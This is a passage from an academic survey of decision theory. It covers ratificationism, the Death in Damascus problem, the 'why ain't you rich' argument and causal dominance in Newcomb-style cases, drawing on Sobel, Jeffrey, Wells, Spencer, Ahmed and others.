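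Even if the link between act and state disappeared, the better choice in the popcorn case would depend on where your two conditional credences meet. With the illustrative values, going is better if they meet above about 45%, and staying is better below that. Khan considers it plausible that such credences move toward each other at the same rate and meet at their average, because there is no reason to favor either one. Here the average is 47.5%, so this rule narrowly favors going. If they met at your original 1%, staying would be much better. Eells's requirement that act and state end up independent is compatible with both results, which supports Sobel's central criticism even if his example is open to dispute.

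### Ratificationism

Richard Jeffrey tried revising evidential theory instead of defending it as it stood. His revision, ratificationism, is the doctrine that the acts worth choosing are the ratifiable ones. An act is ratifiable if it is at least as desirable as any alternative on the supposition that you have finally decided on it. Sobel writes a* for the decision to do a. Then a is ratifiable if and only if, for every alternative b,

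EV(a | a*) ≥ EV(b | a*).

The comparison makes sense only if you might decide on one act and end up doing another, so the theory has to treat decisions as distinct from acts and prior to them. But it avoids causal notions, which Jeffrey wanted to keep out of his system. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes ratifiability as an equilibrium concept for individual decisions.

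Jeffrey's prisoner's dilemma shows how the rule can improve on maximizing Desirability. As before, each prisoner gets −4 if both confess and −1 if neither does, while a lone confessor gets 0 and the other gets −10. You regard your decision as a strong clue to what the other prisoner will do, but given that decision, your actual act is no further evidence about him. If you have finally decided to confess, he will probably confess too, so confessing is worth about −4 and staying silent about −10. Confessing is therefore ratifiable. If you have finally decided to stay silent, he will probably stay silent too, so confessing would be worth about 0 and staying silent about −1. Silence is therefore not ratifiable, and the rule recommends confessing, as causal decision theory does.

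Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant that reverses this. Suppose that whatever might stop you from carrying out your decision would probably affect the other prisoner in the same way. If you made a final decision to confess but stayed silent after all, that would be a sign that he was staying silent too. So even given a final decision to confess, silence is worth about −1 and confessing about −4. Confessing is therefore no longer ratifiable, but silence is. Jeffrey was still sure that confessing was the right choice, so the variant turned him against ratificationism.

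Sobel accepts the counterexample but finds it contrived. A change of mind doesn't count as a slip, because the rule supposes that the decision is final. The remaining slips are accidents such as a cerebral hemorrhage or a secret dose of truth serum, and it is hard to see why you would expect these to happen to both prisoners or to neither.

Eells and Elliott Sober offered a different defense against cases like van Fraassen's. They held that an agent who sees a point in deliberating must believe that any slips between choice and act are random with respect to the state in question. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that slips can be far from random without making one act inevitable. Deliberation still has a point in those cases, so a theory of rational choice should handle them correctly.

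The popcorn case gives Sobel a counterexample that doesn't depend on matching accidents. Suppose you have finally decided to go. If you then failed to go, the likely explanation would be something like a passing truck, which has no bearing on whether the lobby has popcorn. Your credence in popcorn would stay at, say, 95%, so going is worth 9 and staying −1.9, which makes going ratifiable. Now suppose you have finally decided to stay. If you went to the lobby anyway, the natural explanation would be that the signal had overridden your decision, which would be excellent evidence of popcorn. Going is again worth about 9, while staying is worth about 0, so staying is not ratifiable. The rule therefore approves going and rejects staying, which Sobel considers the only sensible act.

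### Samarra

The popcorn manager wants you to find what you came for, but in the Samarra problem the predictor is Death, who waits wherever he expects you to go. The name comes from an old tale of a man who flees to Samarra to escape Death, not knowing that Death already has an appointment to meet him there. Sobel (1998) discusses the problem alongside Newcomb's in *Puzzles for the Will*.

Khan gives numbers for Death in Damascus, a problem with the same structure. Tereza can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10, death is worth 0, and the journey subtracts 1.

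| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

Let x be her credence that Death is in Aleppo. The causal value of staying is 10x and that of fleeing is 9 − 10x. Suppose Death's forecasts are 99% reliable. If Tereza is sure that she will stay, x is 0.01, so staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing 8.9, and she should flee. But if she becomes sure that she will flee, x rises to 0.99, so staying is worth 9.9 and fleeing −0.9. Whichever act she settles on, the other looks much better. The two are equal only when x is 0.45, which requires her to be about 45% confident that she will flee. She is then undecided, and becoming more confident that she will do either act makes the other more attractive.

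According to Fischer, Sobel concludes that the Samarra problem has no rational solution because no choice could be ratified on reflection. Sobel also criticizes ratificationism, but his popcorn argument is directed at a test that uses evidential values. Staying in the cinema passes a similar test that uses causal values, because once you have decided to stay you are still nearly sure that there is no popcorn. In Samarra, neither act passes this causal test. Sobel could therefore require a rational choice to be stable without giving up his verdict about popcorn.

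Evidential theory has no such difficulty with Tereza's choice. She will probably die either way, so staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing −0.9, and she should stay and avoid the journey. It is debatable whether this is an advantage, because the theory recommends staying even if she has firmly decided to stay and therefore believes that she would almost certainly survive if she left.

Causal theorists have looked for something better than perpetual indecision. Khan reports that James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius recommend a mixed act, in which Tereza lets a chance device decide, with the probability of fleeing set slightly below a half. This is the only option she would have no reason to regret choosing, but it helps only if she has such a device. Khan also finds that Huttegger's model generally would not bring evidential theory to the same answer. For example, if Tereza's credence that Death is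 in Aleppo starts at 1% given that she stays and 99% given that she flees, and the two credences meet at their average, she ends up certain that she will stay.

Others deny that instability matters. Wlodek Rabinowicz once gave it some weight but came to believe that it provides no reasons for or against an option. Armendt defends a similar view with a problem in which a reliable predictor has forecast only whether you will choose C:

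| | C forecast | C not forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

Only B is ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once you have decided on it. If you decide on A, the forecast was probably "not C" and B looks better, and if you decide on C, A looks better. Eells and William Harper concluded that B is the correct choice. But if you are more than 50% confident that the predictor forecast C, causal theory recommends A, and Armendt thinks you should take it. You should use anything you may learn from watching yourself deliberate, but causal theory doesn't need a separate requirement of stability.

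By this standard, Tereza does have a rational choice whenever x differs from 0.45. If x is 0.3, fleeing is worth 6 and staying 3, so she should flee. But she can foresee how the decision will change x. Sobel has the stronger position if rationality requires her to take that into account before she acts, and Armendt does if it requires only that she act on what she believes now. Sobel compared these standards in *Maximization, Stability of Decision, and Actions in Accordance with Reason* (1990), which distinguishes an agent's beliefs just before an action from their beliefs at the time of it.

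### What to hope for

The third-person and non-action problems in Sobel's 1991 paper extend the dispute from the agent's own choices to what one should hope for when someone else acts or nobody does.

Such cases are easy to construct. Suppose a friend is about to face a 99% reliable predictor and you want her to do well. If you learned that she will take one box, you would expect her to win about $990,000, and if you learned that she will take both, about $11,000. You hope she takes one box if you hope for the best news, but both if you hope for what would do her the most good, since taking both would make her $1,000 richer. For a case without any act, imagine a pleasant, harmless tingling that is an early symptom of a serious illness. An evidential maximizer hopes not to feel it, but a causal maximizer should hope to feel it, because the tingling is enjoyable and doesn't cause the illness.

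Eells's defense helps little here. Your beliefs and desires don't produce your friend's choice, so her choice is just as informative once you know them, and no one's beliefs or desires produce the tingling. But these cases don't obviously favor causal theory. Many people would hope not to feel the tingling, and would be glad to hear that their friend had taken one box.

A causal theorist could say that what we should hope someone does depends on what the act is evidence for, while what we should choose depends on what the act would cause. Sobel's reason for thinking the cases relevant counts against this answer. He says they matter if a good theory of rational choice should fit smoothly into a good theory of rational desires for facts. The two theories don't fit together smoothly if you would be right to hope that your friend takes one box and she would be right to take both.

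## Evidentialists who reject the problem or take one box

Eells, with metatickles, and Jeffrey, with ratifiable acts, both tried to derive two-boxing from evidential ideas, but other evidentialists see no need to. Sobel placed these two attempts in the middle of a range of responses. He wrote in 1986 that some philosophers allege that Newcomblike problems are incoherent or irrelevant, and he answered them in a separate paper. Others simply reply, "Just one box for me, thank you," which he called "stonewalling".

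### Jeffrey's later view

Jeffrey once accepted the problem as a genuine decision problem, with two-boxing as the solution. In a later piece, *Chapter 4: Decision*, he rejects it, arguing that it is ill posed.

His argument is about how your credences change while you deliberate. As you make up your mind, your credence in each act changes until one of them is close to 1. If you think the act influences some state, your credence in the state given the act should stay the same throughout. For example, how likely you think a light is to come on if you press the switch doesn't depend on how likely you are to press it. In Newcomb's problem, your credence in the state given the act doesn't stay the same, because some hidden factor influences both.

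To show how, Jeffrey imagines an urn with an unknown mix of one-box and two-box tickets. Your choice and the predictor's forecast are independent draws from it. If you start out thinking every mix is equally likely, the million is 33 percentage points more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing. As you become surer of your choice, you also become surer of the mix, so your choice gives you less evidence about the forecast. Two-boxing has the higher Desirability once the gap falls below 0.1 points, which takes about a minute in Jeffrey's illustration.

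Jeffrey's main example is an idea that the statistician R. A. Fisher took seriously, that a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer. In Jeffrey's version, a smoker with the bad form of the gene has a 90% chance of continuing to smoke and a 20% chance of cancer, while for a smoker with the good form the chances are 50% and 1%. A smoker who is 30% confident of having the bad form should put her chance of cancer at 9.3% if she continues and 2.5% if she quits, so continuing looks worse. Yet if she learned which form she had, continuing would look better either way. Jeffrey agrees that she would be foolish to quit, but says there is "no decision left for you to make", since her genes already fix which set of odds applies to her. He compares Newcomb problems to Escher's endless staircase, which makes sense step by step but not as a whole.

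It is strange to say that someone with an even chance of quitting has no decision to make. Sobel said this only of agents who are certain that just one act is possible. Jeffrey also concedes that in the original problem you can surely reach out and take one box or both. And if quitting would be foolish, one act is better than the other whether or not we call the situation a decision, and causal theory recommends that act.

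Other philosophers have doubted the problem's coherence on different grounds. Spencer reports in *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 collection of the same title, that José Luis Bermúdez argues no ideal agent could face the problem. In the same collection, Huw Price and Yang Liu pose a dilemma. If causation depends on the agent's point of view, taking one box can cause the million to be there, and causal theory recommends it too. If causation is objective, they find it mysterious that rational choice should depend on it. Spencer suggests in answer to the second point that a rational agent aims at the result an act would actually have, which depends on causation.

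### Realistic cases

Ahmed makes the charge of irrelevance in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, where he examines medical, economic and psychological cases as well as the prisoner's dilemma. He accepts only the prisoner's dilemma as a realistic Newcomb problem. He uses a defense like Eells's for the medical cases. If a gene makes people smoke by making them want to, a smoker who notices her desire learns nothing further about the gene from smoking.

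Schwarz objects in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* that a rational agent may not know her own desires. Decision theory requires her to choose the act that is best by her beliefs and desires, and she can do that without being able to say what they are. He describes a gene that causes both cancer and an overwhelming desire to smoke. Carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than avoid both. You lack the gene but don't know it, and you like smoking only slightly. Since every carrier smokes, not smoking would show that you lack the gene, so evidential theory recommends it. Causal theory recommends smoking. Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the case is coherent, and it seems odd that you could fail to notice whether you had an overwhelming desire.

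A case can also be realistic without a real predictor, as long as the agent believes in one. Schwarz suggests an experiment in which you swallow a pill that, the experimenter says, stops you forming memories for a few minutes. He shows you a transparent box containing $10 and an opaque box, and promises to give your winnings to your favorite charity. He says that you took the same pill and faced the same choice yesterday, and that he has put $1,000 in the opaque box today only if you took that box alone then. You have seen him predict other people's choices correctly, though they may have been paid actors. Schwarz thinks many people would be more than 80% confident that the experimenter was telling the truth. With these sums, evidential theory recommends taking only the opaque box as long as the $1,000 is more than one percentage point likelier given that choice than given that you take both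 boxes.

This shows that ordinary people could face a Newcomb problem, but not that evidential theory would recommend the wrong choice to them, because people will presumably disagree about the pill case as they do about the original. So Ahmed can give up the claim that such cases are unrealistic and still deny that any realistic case clearly refutes his theory.

### The argument from wealth

Many philosophers simply take one box. In a survey of the profession that Spencer cites, about 55% of respondents took a stand, and about 40% of those were one-boxers. Their best-known argument is that they end up richer. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, sets it out like this:

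1. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow evidential theory are richer, on average, than people who follow causal theory.
2. The best explanation is that evidential theory gives rational advice and causal theory gives irrational advice.
3. Therefore, in Newcomb's problem, evidential theory gives rational advice and causal theory does not.

Wells thinks this is better than arguing directly that one-boxing has the higher expected return. The expected return is the same as the evidential expected value, so a causal theorist would deny that rational people maximize it.

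Causal theorists accept the first premise and reject the second. One-boxers are richer, they say, because the predictor usually offers them a full box. This reply goes back to Gibbard and Harper. Wells illustrates it with a case in which an observer fills the opaque box only for people with blue eyes. A blue-eyed person who takes one box usually leaves with $1,000,000, and a green-eyed person who takes both usually leaves with $1,000. Nobody would infer that taking one box is wise. Even evidential theory recommends both boxes here, because you know the color of your eyes. Now suppose that Newcomb's predictor scans brains for some neural property that one-boxers tend to have. That property gets them the million just as blue eyes did. Paul Weirich, reviewing Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, notes that causal theorists concede that it could be rational to turn yourself into a one-boxer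 if you knew about the problem before the prediction.

Ahmed replies that an outcome should count as an opportunity for you if your confidence in it depends on what you currently intend. One-boxers and two-boxers facing an imperfect predictor then have the same opportunities, and one-boxers use them better. Spencer objects that, on this account, we could give poor people the opportunity to become rich just by deluding them into thinking that hard work would make them rich. The objection seems right, because someone choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 has better opportunities than someone choosing between nothing and $1,000, whatever either of them believes.

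### Wells's coin toss

Wells wanted a case where everyone has the same chances and evidentialists still do worse. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. You can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts which you will do and sets a light. It turns the light on if the box holds the check and it predicts you will take the box for free. It turns the light off if the box holds the invoice and it predicts you will buy the box. In the other two cases, it tosses a coin to set the light. You can look at the light for free before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

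If the predictor is always right, the evidential values after looking are:

| | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

With the light on, for example, buying is a sure sign of the check, while taking the box for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the invoice. So evidential theory recommends buying whatever the light shows, although the $3,000 spent on buying is wasted. An evidentialist who foresees this expects to lose $2,000 on average if she looks. So she pays the $2,000 fee instead of looking, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A causal theorist looks, takes the box for free anyway, and gains $1,000 on average.

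An evidentialist might answer that she would do as well as the causal theorist if she could bind herself in advance to look and then not buy. Wells points out that the causal theorist can't bind herself either, so this inability doesn't explain why the causal theorist does better.

Ahmed's *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) denies that Wells has described a problem in which evidentialists do worse despite having the same opportunities. Ahmed finds four possible decision problems in the example and argues that evidentialists do at least as well in each. According to Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), part of the complaint is that the two agents start with different evidence, because each knows which theory she will follow later. But this is also true of Newcomb's problem, where the two-boxer expects an empty box and the one-boxer a full one,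 so if the difference undermines Wells's comparison, it also undermines the one-boxers' comparison.

Weatherson adds a case that avoids the complaint. You see how a fair coin landed and announce Up or Down. A demon that has already predicted your strategy hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. Your payoffs are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
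| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone says Up after heads. After tails, an evidentialist says Down. The demon foresees this and guesses correctly, so she gets 44. If she were disposed to say Up, the demon would learn nothing and guess at random, and she would average 34. Overall she averages 42. Gallow's version of causal decision theory recommends Up after tails too, so the demon always guesses at random and the average is 127.

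Weatherson doesn't conclude that Gallow is right. If the 400 were less than 60, evidentialists would be richer on average, but the 400 can no longer be won after tails, which is the only point where the theories disagree. Average wealth shows which theory would have been profitable to adopt beforehand. An evidentialist who evaluates each choice by what can still happen can't also test the choice by average wealth.

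### Horwich's objections

Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argues that everyday decisions can't settle the dispute, because evidential and causal theory agree about them. He gives four other reasons to reject causal theory: it is more complex, it implies that in some situations every possible act is irrational, it has an arbitrary time bias, and it separates what we ought to do from what we ought to hope for.

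The complaint about complexity has some merit. Evidential theory needs no information about causes, and Weatherson counts four families of causal theory that disagree when the better act depends on the forecast. But simplicity matters only if the simpler theory gives equally good advice. The complaint about irrational acts applies to Sobel, who thought the Samarra problem had no rational solution, but not to Armendt, who lets the agent act on her present beliefs. As for time bias, causal theory recommends one-boxing if the choice causes an earlier forecast, so its advice depends on the direction of causation, not on the order of events. According to Spencer's review, Melissa Fusco argues that evidential theory also leads to time bias.

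The objection about hope is harder to dismiss. Schwarz argues in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that causal theorists must accept that rational agents sometimes choose an undesirable act when a more desirable one is available. Since Sobel wanted choice and hope to fit together, he would have to say that a two-boxer should also hope to take both boxes, even though taking one would be better news.

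Wells's coin toss shows that evidential theory also has a gap between hope and choice. Before looking at the light, the evidentialist hopes that she won't buy the box. After looking, she ought to buy it according to her own theory, and she knew this in advance. She can reply that her hopes changed with her evidence, and that she always does what she hopes to do at the time. Horwich's objection therefore favors evidential theory if hope and choice need to agree only at the time of acting, but it loses much of its force if they should also agree over time.

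### Dominance without a guarantee

In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells defend two-boxing but reject a principle that two-boxers have used to argue for it, that it is never rational to choose a causally dominated act. In their counterexample, you press a white or a black button, with either hand, and receive what is in the box of that color. One box holds $100 and the other is empty. A predictor who wants to frustrate you has put the money in the box he expected you not to choose. Using your right hand earns an extra $5, but the predictor is 90% reliable about right-handed presses and only 50% reliable about left-handed ones.

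With the location of the money held fixed, using your right hand gets you $5 more whichever button you press. But people who use their right hand average $15, while those who use their left average $50. Spencer and Wells conclude that you should use your left hand. They deny that this helps one-boxers, because in this case everyone chooses in a room containing $105, so those who use their right hand can't blame their lower winnings on poorer opportunities.

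Sobel can't answer this case with his remark that dominance is incidental, because a right-handed press also always has the highest causal expected value. None of the four presses is stable, because whichever you decide on, another looks better. He could say, as he did of Samarra, that the problem has no rational solution, but that is harder to believe when one kind of press earns more than three times as much as the other.

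Spencer and Wells explain the difference from Newcomb's problem by what can guide a choice. If you decide to take both boxes, you still know that taking both is best. If you decide on a right-handed press, you expect to have picked the wrong button. They replace the dominance argument with this one:

1. If you can know that an act would in fact have the best result, and could still know it on the supposition that you choose that act, you are rationally required to choose it.
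2. In Newcomb's problem, you can know this about taking both boxes.
3. Therefore, you are rationally required to take both boxes.

A one-boxer has to reject the first premise, and Ahmed suggested a way to do so. He would judge an act by what you would expect from it if you knew every fact that your choice gives no evidence about, rather than by what it would in fact bring about. Spencer and Wells test this on a choice among an envelope with $40, box A and box B. If the predictor expected you to take one of the boxes, it put $100 in the other, and if it expected you to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. If the $100 is in A, taking A would have the best result, but Ahmed's measure ranks the envelope first, because your choice is evidence about where the money is.

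Schwarz also observes that the "ought" of objective consequentialism, which concerns what would really be best, evaluates acts causally. He thinks this gives some intuitive motivation for evaluating rational choices causally too. A determined one-boxer can still accept Ahmed's verdict about the envelope, but must then deny that the best act is the one that would leave you with the most money.
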